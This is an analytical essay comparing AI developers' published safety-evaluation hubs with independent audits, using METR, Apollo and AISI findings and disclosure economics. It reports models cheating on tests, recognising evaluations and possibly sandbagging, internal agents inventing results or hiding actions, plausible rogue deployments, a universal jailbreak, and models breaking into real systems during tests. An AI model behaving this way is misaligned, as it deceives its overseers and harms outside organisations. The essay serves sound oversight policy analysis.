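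An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the criticisms. METR still thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would act on a bad motive without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's report with the private one, which readers couldn't see, and judged the redactions small, clearly marked and justified.

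Anthropic again had the right to review METR's text before publication, and it made no changes. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information. Some of METR's conclusions still depended on trust. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

The two reviews covered different risks and models, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful. The older models were also easier to clear, because Anthropic could point to obvious mistakes that Opus 4 made on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, its models were too capable for many of the tests to be useful, and a survey of staff was a poor replacement.

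Between these two reviews, METR (2026) examined a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR again wrote two versions of its review, one for the text of 11 February and one for a revised text that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Outside review therefore seems to have led Anthropic to revise its arguments more than once, which is useful even when the conclusion stays the same.

### The August 2026 risk report

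Anthropic's next company-wide risk report, of 14 August 2026, had no such review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested one but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic instead published a review by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model had access to internal documents, messages and code, and finished the review in 24 minutes. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for removing all mention of an informative incident. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms and admitting that they were fair. But a company's own product is not a third party, and readers can't tell whether outside reviewers would have found more serious problems.

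The August report also corrected the February one. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

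METR stated that its review covered only the section on automated research, so this problem was outside its scope. Still, a reader who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic's February report might have thought that METR had also checked the biological safeguards. Testing the filters would not have revealed the problem either, because they worked where Anthropic had switched them on. An auditor would have needed to get a list of every place where people could use the models and check each one.

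### When an outsider changes how to read a score

Some outside work changes what a published figure means without changing the figure itself. For example, OpenAI reported that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded successes gained by exploiting the test.

Reviewing individual successes can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model passes 10 of 20 tasks that each take a person 13 hours. Its time horizon at 50% reliability is then 13 hours. If reviewers disqualify 4 of the 10 passes for cheating, the success rate at that length drops to 30%. The time horizon must then be shorter, perhaps much shorter if the model also cheated on other long tasks.

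The lower figure is the better estimate of how much honest work GPT-5.4 could do. It is only partly reassuring about safety, because a model that looks for loopholes in a test might also look for them in a customer's systems. A careful report therefore needs to include both figures and the number of disqualified successes. OpenAI could have published all this by running the same tasks and reading the results, but none of the tests in its hub at launch involved long tasks.

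*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so the problem extends beyond METR's tasks. Developers' own capability scores probably need checking for cheating too.

Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.5 raises a different problem, which would remain even if every answer were correct. Apollo looked for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. It placed GPT-5.5 in situations where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's knowledge or refuse to release it. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. A hub could have published these figures as strong evidence that the model doesn't hide its abilities.

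However, Apollo also read the model's reasoning. The signs of evaluation awareness that it found in 52% of samples came from these situations, where sandbagging would have benefited the model. It found none in the comparison samples. The threat of losing knowledge or being withheld probably made the test recognisable. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it would do so anyway, or because it recognised that it was being tested. Both explanations are consistent with the scores.

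Apollo could see this only because OpenAI gave it access to the reasoning traces, which both Apollo and METR have used in evaluations since GPT-5. OpenAI has the same traces and could report such findings itself. But a company has an obvious reason to stop looking once a score reaches 100%, and readers of a hub wouldn't know whether anyone had looked further.

Outside specialists can also find weaknesses that a fixed test misses. The AI Security Institute found a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across the harmful cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's hub measured resistance to fixed sets of jailbreaks, so a model could score well there and still have a serious weakness that only a skilled attacker would discover.

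### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, published by Mezha, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, support for dangerous actions, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to get around safety checks. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini similar to its own models but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models tested were sycophantic to some degree, with the exception of o3.

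OpenAI's hub had opened three months earlier without a test for sycophancy, so its scores could not have shown that result. OpenAI's tests of Claude models were much closer to what the hub already measured. They covered the instruction hierarchy, jailbreaks and hallucinations, as well as scheming. The Claude models did well on the instruction hierarchy and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

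Competitors are well qualified to test each other and have a reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reasons to be lenient, since each may want a favourable report in return. Relations between Anthropic and OpenAI were poor at the time. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. Anthropic's tests left out GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, so customers learned little about the model they were most likely to use next. The exchange was voluntary, and neither company was independent enough for it to count as an audit.

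### Dashboards run by outsiders

Some organisations test publicly available models and publish comparisons without asking the developers for special access. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. Rates of *reward hacking*, where a model earns a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, varied widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%.

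The non-profit Center for AI Safety runs a similar index called CheatBench. Its results, as reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, look quite different.

| Model | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 39% |
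| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (version not given) |
| Gemini | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) | 75% (version not given) |
| DeepSeek | – | 75% (version not given) |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked far ahead of the Grok and Gemini models on both indexes, which makes that difference more believable. But the percentages depend heavily on the tasks. Opus 5.5 cheated nearly three times as often on CheatBench as on the other index, even though it came first on CheatBench and the next model cheated 39% of the time. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. A business should therefore be wary of treating either figure as the rate it will see in its own office.

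Small differences in Gray Swan's ranking also deserve caution. The reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, though not for the gap between 4% and 50%.

Even a low rate of cheating may matter for a model that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, and that developers should aim for a rate very close to 0%. If a model cheats 4.1% of the time and has 20 independent opportunities in a day, the chance that it cheats at least once is about 57% (1 − 0.959²⁰). At a rate of 0.8%, the chance is about 15%.

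The tracker ranks models differently on prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. A customer who looked only at reward hacking might dismiss Google's models, even though some of them are the most resistant to prompt injection, an equally practical risk.

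Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies it ranks. For example, it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia and has worked with several developers on prompt injection. Nvidia ranked last, which suggests that the partnership did not raise its score, though a single result can't rule out subtler influence on the choice of tests.

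These dashboards publish embarrassing results for many companies on the same test, which developers' own pages rarely do. Developers could provide the figures for their own models, but they would first have to agree on a common method. The dashboards can't show how a company uses its unreleased models, what its internal tests found, or whether it follows its own policies.

### METR's assessment of four companies

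METR had much deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, with full access to the models' reasoning. They also gave METR confidential information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one.

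METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that between mid-February and mid-March, the period it studied, the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

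The report also documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Readers would have learned almost nothing about this from a public chatbot's scores, because the risk came from models and working practices inside the companies.

The terms were better in one respect than those of METR's reviews for Anthropic, because no company could veto the joint report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it.

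Other terms protected the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on the other four and had no way of knowing that the worst cases were missing. METR doesn't report any withdrawals, but under these terms it would not have disclosed them.

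Companies could also redact or anonymise any of their confidential information. METR promised to point out only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings. Leaving out claims it couldn't defend is ordinary caution, but METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator might want. METR stands by its conclusions. Given these admissions, the report is good evidence that the problems it describes were real, but weaker evidence that there were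 no worse ones.

### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

In its next major investigation, METR returned to the question it had raised in the spring, whether AI could speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic supplied internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and let METR interview employees. The data included test results for unreleased models.

In November, METR concluded that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This happened while people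 still controlled the research, which supports METR's objection to the February report. That report had treated AI's inability to fully automate research as sufficient reassurance.

Some of the evidence has the same weakness as the survey of 16 employees. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had good reason to distrust such estimates, and this one is far larger than the measured increase in the rate of progress. However, the two figures measure different things, since staff can work faster without models improving at the same rate.

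Anthropic's own publications had already shown much of the headline result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the company had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. Adding the newer internal models raised this to about 1.9, a difference well within METR's margin of error. METR's access mattered more for explaining the acceleration and judging whether it would continue. METR found no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

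Readers can't check that last finding properly, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said the redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors and show others how to go faster.

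That is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy also means that the public has to rely on METR's judgement where the stakes are highest. METR has some independence from Anthropic because it is funded by donations and refuses payment for evaluations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it accepts access to the companies' models and free use of them, including for its own research and engineering. A second outside team with the same access could have tested METR's conclusions without making the details public.

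The findings may have consequences under Anthropic's own policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. This was her own reading of the policy, not a formal METR finding. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### When outside tests reached real systems

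Outside testing can also cause harm. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, told OpenAI on 29 July 2026 that one of its tests had gone wrong. Irregular had asked models to find hidden information in a simulated network and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The target's made-up name also happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

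OpenAI (2026) described the weakness in the website as basic and attributed the connection to an error by the tester rather than a clever escape by the model. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its investigation was continuing. It paused the tests, added safeguards, and reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same testing environment.

A day after Irregular's warning, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. These incidents also involved an outside partner's testing environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and all four came from tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The Next Web saw this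 as a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures.

Anthropic shares the blame with its partner. As thezvi pointed out, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests, and the company noticed only when a security incident at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Test scores did not reveal the problem because they measure whether a model completed the exercise, not whether its target was real.

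The AI Security Institute had a separate incident in the same month. It had given the models internet access so that they could work more like real attackers, but had not told them clearly how they could use it. It identified 19 events outside the intended limits, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

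These failures show that evaluators need secure facilities and constant monitoring as well as good questions. Evaluators often switch off some safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, so a mistake can be more dangerous in a test than in ordinary use. Developers' own models and test environments have caused similar problems, so the failures are not a reason to leave testing to developers. OpenAI promised to review how it approves high-risk outside tests, including requests for internet access and lower safeguards.

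METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, with access to the models and their training data. Anthropic agreed to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. In a letter on Rep. Casar's website, members of the US Congress asked whether Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date.

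## Whether published results can replace an audit

Outside assessments are slow and expensive, and in 2026 some of them led to break-ins at real organisations. Better publication might make many of them unnecessary. The best argument for this doesn't ask anyone to trust the developer. It holds that a developer that publishes enough has no profitable way to mislead people, because:

1. Outsiders can check enough of the published results to expose a false one.
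2. Exposure costs the developer more than the falsehood gains.
3. Readers treat silence as bad news, so the developer publishes its unfavourable results too.
4. The published tests bear on the risks that readers care about.

If all four claims hold, a sceptical reader can learn about as much from a good hub as from an auditor's report, and can do so sooner and for free. In practice, each claim holds for only some results.

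### Catching a false score

Outsiders can check many claims about a released model. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers safely 99% of the time on a test, when the real rate is 97%. An outsider who sends the model 500 of the same prompts should get about 15 unsafe answers, rather than the 5 expected at 99%. If the reported rate were correct, 15 or more unsafe answers would turn up less than once in a thousand tries. This check costs little to run. Outsiders don't have to repeat every test, because a developer that can't predict which scores they will check risks being caught on any false one.

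An outsider trying to reproduce a developer's published result needs the same prompts, model version and grading rules. Developers have a good reason to keep prompts secret, since later models might train on them. If a developer reports 99% and an outsider gets 97% with different prompts, the developer's figure may still be correct, because the new prompts may be harder. For the same reason, Claude Opus 5.5's very different cheating rates on Gray Swan's index and CheatBench can both be right. A developer could let outsiders check its results by showing a few of them its prompts in confidence, but they would then have non-public access and be doing part of an auditor's job.

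A more serious problem is that developers know which results nobody else can repeat. No outsider could have rerun Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, and the public can't test internal models or versions with the safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely includes a test's precise conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Outside checks therefore protect readers fairly well against a false score for everyday chatbot behaviour, but much less against a false claim about weapons or automated research, which could do far more damage.

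### The price of getting caught

Lying can be profitable even when exposure would be very expensive, if exposure is unlikely. Suppose a false result would let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, while exposure would cost it $400 million in lost business. On average, the lie is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 50 / 400, or 12.5%. The chance is probably higher than that for a score that anyone can re-test, but it may be close to zero for a claim about an internal model.

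Dye (2013) assumes that even when the law requires companies to disclose, they weigh the penalties and the chance of detection against the gain from silence. Legal penalties for false statements about AI safety give developers more to lose if they are caught, but don't help anyone discover that a statement is false.

AI developers have reputations to protect, because many of their customers pay every month and can switch to a competitor. Evidence from restaurants suggests that repeat business matters, since hygiene tends to be worse in places with many tourists, who seldom come back, according to an article in the magazine Choices. But the victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have been the developer's customer. Some of the damage from a scandal may also fall on more careful competitors. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004)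 notes that the whole industry often bears the costs when self-regulation fails.

The American chemical industry is a useful test of how well reputational pressure works without outside checks. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress once a year, in a report signed by the chief executive. The association didn't require anyone else to check these reports, and it had not expelled any member for breaking the rules.

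In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other firms. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports that plants had to file with the American government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of business.

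Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms and plants. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind its competitors.

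King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made careless firms look careful. One weakness in their data is that members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants with a method designed to correct for firms' choice to join. Later researchers cite their work as further evidence that the programme was counterproductive. Some researchers have found better results for other voluntary pollution programmes.

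A safety evaluation hub has one clear advantage over Responsible Care: it publishes scores, which are easier to challenge than the descriptions of their activities that chemical firms sent to their association. The study also partly supports publication, because King and Lenox could judge the programme only by using reports that the plants had filed themselves. Those reports differ from a hub in an important way, however, because the government decided which chemicals the plants had to report. The industry has since added outside checks to Responsible Care, and nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

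Even a very large penalty can't make a company disclose a problem it hasn't noticed. This may be why Anthropic didn't disclose sooner that its biological-weapons filters were not running on its contractors' platforms.

### When silence counts as bad news

There is a mathematical argument for the claim that developers will publish their bad results. Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, each published a version of it in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom considers a salesman who can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it.

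Suppose that firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that every firm knows its own score, and that publishing costs nothing. Readers might first assume that a silent firm is average, with a score of 50. Every firm above 50 would then publish, because its score is higher than readers assume. The remaining silent firms score between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Once readers realise this, they treat silence as a score of 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 publish too. The average for silent firms falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on towards 0.

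Economists call this process *unravelling*. To see where it ends, let T be the score at which a firm does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Silent firms score between 0 and T, so their average is T / 2, and readers assume a silent firm has that score. The firm at T is indifferent only if T = T / 2, which means that T = 0. So every firm except the very worst publishes, even without a law or an auditor.

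This result requires readers to know that every firm has a score. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers can withhold information that would affect their company's share price because some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Smith derives the general formula in lecture slides from Stanford University, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

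Suppose that half of the firms have never run the test, and that their true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 100. Two groups now stay silent:

- The firms with no result make up 0.5 of all firms, and their average quality is 50.
- The firms with a result below T make up 0.5 × T / 100 of all firms, and their average is T / 2.

Readers can't distinguish between these groups, so they give every silent firm the average for both groups together. A firm with a score of exactly T must again be indifferent, which gives:

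T = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × T / 100 × T / 2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × T / 100)

Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives 0.5T + 0.005T² = 25 + 0.0025T². Collecting terms and multiplying by 400 gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is T = −100 + √20,000, or about 41.4.

Firms that score below about 41 therefore stay silent, and readers treat every silent firm as if it had scored 41. This greatly benefits a firm that scored 5. Firms that never ran the test lose, because their average quality is 50. About 71% of all firms are silent, and 29% of those are hiding a bad result. Readers can't tell which ones, even though they know exactly how the firms behave.

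Far fewer untested firms would still prevent full disclosure. The same method gives a cut-off of about 24 if 10% of firms have no result, and about 9 if 1% have none.

Publishing can also harm a firm, a case Smith's slides cover separately. If every firm has a score but publishing does as much harm as losing 10 points, the firm that is indifferent between publishing and staying silent has a score T where T − 10 = T / 2, so every firm below 20 stays silent. For an AI developer, the harm might be that a result helps competitors or reveals to criminals which attacks work.

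### Which version fits AI developers?

Full unravelling is most plausible for well-known tests. A large developer almost certainly tests whether its models resist jailbreaks, so readers could reasonably be suspicious if it published no score. Even then, it might have withheld the result because of the burden of publishing it.

Dye's version fits new or specialised tests better. In April 2025, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was withholding a bad sycophancy result for the faulty GPT-4o update or had no result at all. In fact, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

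Also, a result missing from a hub doesn't always mean the model did badly. Anthropic's hub entry for Opus 5.5 leaves out results on surveillance, where the model did worse than its predecessor, and on elections, where it did about as well. Both results are in the system card, but many people who use a hub will never open a document that long.

Developers sometimes publish results that they would hide under the simple theory. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had become significantly worse on a self-harm test. Smith notes that company managers also often release bad news, and suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they delay. These motives are real, so a developer that withholds results isn't always hiding the worst ones. But the motives vary from company to company, and a sceptical reader can't tell how strong they were in a particular case.

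### How diners treated missing grades

Restaurants in Los Angeles County provide a test of how the public responds when a business doesn't display its inspection grade. In January 1998 the county's health inspectors began giving each restaurant a grade card, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others left the choice to the owner. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared scores and revenue at 13,544 restaurants before and after the change.

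Inspection scores rose by 4.40 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. Many owners with a choice probably expected to lose it soon, since most cities made display compulsory within the year. Jin and Leslie therefore don't treat the similar increases as strong evidence for or against unravelling, which would have made compulsion almost unnecessary.

The revenue figures are less encouraging for voluntary disclosure. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Where display was voluntary, Jin and Leslie found no statistically significant difference between the effects for restaurants with an A, a B, a C or no grade yet. They suggest that the news coverage had led diners to think display was compulsory everywhere, so people who saw no card assumed the inspector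 hadn't come yet. In Dye's theory, the same confusion lets bad firms hide. If diners didn't hold a missing card against a restaurant, readers of a hub seem even less likely to notice a missing test.

Jin and Leslie also reported that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, the finding that made the study famous. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. As it faded, admissions also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Applied to those counties, the original method would have shown almost the same benefit.

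In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but accepted that the fall was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In their response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) asked whether one county's policy could have affected the whole region so immediately. The grades may still have prevented some illness, since Ho and colleagues say in an earlier version of their paper that the better methods could miss even a substantial effect.

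This dispute doesn't affect the findings on inspection scores and revenue, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. Those findings are good evidence that simple public grades can influence both customers and businesses. But government inspectors gave the grades, and restaurants couldn't choose which parts of the kitchen the inspectors looked at. The study therefore supports publishing the results of independent inspections, and offers little support for letting companies inspect themselves.

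### The best 4 of 12 results

Selective disclosure can make a developer look much safer than it is even when every published score is accurate. Suppose a developer runs 12 equally valid tests of the same property. Each result is the model's true score plus random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If the developer publishes all 12, the average of the results will be close to the true score.

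Now suppose the developer publishes only the 4 best of its 12 results. On average, the highest of the 12 is 1.63 standard deviations above the true score, and the next three are 1.12, 0.79 and 0.54 above it. These four figures average 1.02, so an average developer appears about one standard deviation better than it is.

If the true score is 80 and the standard deviation of the error is 5 points, the four published results will average about 85 and the eight unpublished ones about 77.5. A developer with a true score of 76 could publish selectively in the same way, show an average of about 81, and look safer than a competitor that scored 80 and published everything.

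Readers could correct for selective reporting if they knew how many tests the developer had run. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only a limited number of results, so the seller reports the best ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many results exist and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one he has seen. People who use a hub usually don't know how many tests were run, so they can't tell how much to subtract from the reported score. The best 4 of 6 results would exaggerate it by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the best 4 of 40 by about 1.7.

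Real safety tests can measure different properties, so low scores may reflect real weaknesses instead of bad luck, and leaving them out hides something users need to know. A developer could also publish misleading scores without meaning to deceive anyone. If staff look harder for faults in tests with disappointing results, and drop the tests where they find one, the remaining scores will be too favourable.

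### Passing the test and failing on the road

Even if a hub's scores are complete and accurate, its tests may not measure the right things. Developers can add tests as they learn, but OpenAI added its sycophancy test only after the faulty GPT-4o update had reached the public. A hub also gives readers no way to ask about a danger that the developer hasn't considered.

Many important risks don't fit into a table of model scores. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. A hub can report how often a model refuses to help a criminal, but scoring whether a thief could steal the model would be much harder, and a truthful answer might help the thief. Brundage and colleagues argue that many such details should stay confidential and that only experts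 can interpret them. Publishing more would therefore only partly solve the problem.

A test can also fail because the product detects it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The laboratory readings were accurate, so repeating the test would have confirmed them. The deception became public in 2015, after outside researchers measured exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. It cost Volkswagen billions of dollars, but the prospect of such a loss hadn't deterred the company.

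Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI safety evaluations proof against deception. An AI evaluation can be deceptive even when no engineer is dishonest, because a model may learn during training to recognise tests and behave differently in them. GPT-5.5 sometimes seemed to recognise tests in Apollo Research's work. A developer could then publish a misleadingly high score in good faith.

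The Volkswagen case supports audits only if the auditors can design tests that the company hasn't seen. Outsiders without special access can also run some tests of this kind, since the researchers who measured the exhaust fumes needed only cars that anyone could buy. With AI models, access to reasoning traces makes this testing much easier, as it did for Apollo.

### What hubs do better

Hubs have advantages in cost and speed that audits can't easily match. A developer already tests its models before release, so adding the scores to a web page costs very little. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. A company that releases a new model every few weeks could post scores for each one, but an audit might not be finished until after customers have stopped using the model it covers.

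Hubs can also cover far more than audits can, because running another 1,000 prompts in another language mostly takes computer time, while interviewing another 20 employees takes both their time and an auditor's. A broad set of scores can help outsiders decide where to look more closely. For example, if a model scores much worse on self-harm in long conversations than in short ones, researchers can start investigating the day the hub publishes the scores.

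Finally, anyone can read a hub and challenge it. A reader who checks the arithmetic can find that Anthropic's figures for child-abuse reports are inconsistent. Much of an audit stays confidential, so the public has to trust the auditor's judgement, as it did when Anthropic redacted part of METR's November findings. An audit by someone careless or not independent may be worth less than a detailed hub whose results anyone can test.

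A hub is enough for some decisions. A small firm that wants a model to answer questions about its opening hours can use published scores to choose two or three candidates, then try them on its own questions. If a score is misleading, the firm will probably notice quickly and can switch easily. A hospital or regulator worried about a rare disaster can't learn by trial and error.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to have some of the advantages of hubs. They propose that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals. They would carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks would monitor the product continuously. These changes would make audits more current but would also require companies to give auditors ongoing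 access to their systems.

### A hub with attested figures

As a compromise, a developer could keep its hub and have an independent auditor *attest* the figures, which means confirming specific statements about them. In the simplest case, the auditor would confirm that each score came from the stated test and model version and that the grading was accurate.

This could take fairly little work. In the invented test from the start, the autograder passed 960 answers, 24 of which were actually harmful. An auditor who reads a random 200 of the 960 should find about 5 of the harmful ones, and would miss all 24 less than 1% of the time. The auditor could also inspect the software that produces the scores and then check a sample of later updates, so the developer could keep the hub current without waiting for a full review each time.

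Checking only the published scores would not stop a developer from publishing just its best ones. In the earlier example, an auditor could truthfully confirm the four best results while readers remained unaware of the other eight. It would be much more useful for the auditor to confirm that the hub lists every safety test the developer has run on the model, including those whose scores it keeps private.

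Milgrom points out that his unravelling result assumes buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Such a list would let them do so. If an auditor could confirm which firms had no result, firms with bad results could no longer hide among them. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, the cut-off for staying silent would fall from 41 to 0, provided publishing cost nothing and readers paid attention. An auditor may never be certain that a list is complete, because staff can try a few prompts informally without recording a test. But a large test that uses a lot of computing power and involves many people is much harder to hide.

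A complete list also gives developers a new reason to avoid tests that might go badly. In the same example, readers would assume an average score of 50 for a firm that could prove it had no result, so a firm that expected to score 30 would do better not to run the test. The auditor would therefore also have to check whether the developer had run the tests that a careful company would run. That requires outside standards and expert judgement, and goes well beyond attesting figures.

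Attestation also depends on the auditor's independence, as the false pollution reports in Gujarat showed. Even independent inspectors can be too lenient. Jin and Leslie found that after Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grades, there was a sharp spike in inspection scores at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. They thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. An attested hub that published exact scores, without pass marks or badges, would reduce the temptation to overlook small failures.

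An attested hub could give customers good reason to believe the scores on the page, which would be an improvement on current hubs. It would not show whether the company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally or whether its managers follow its safety policy. Readers who see an auditor's name on the page might assume that someone had checked these things too. They could then trust the company more than they would with an ordinary hub, without any better reason to.

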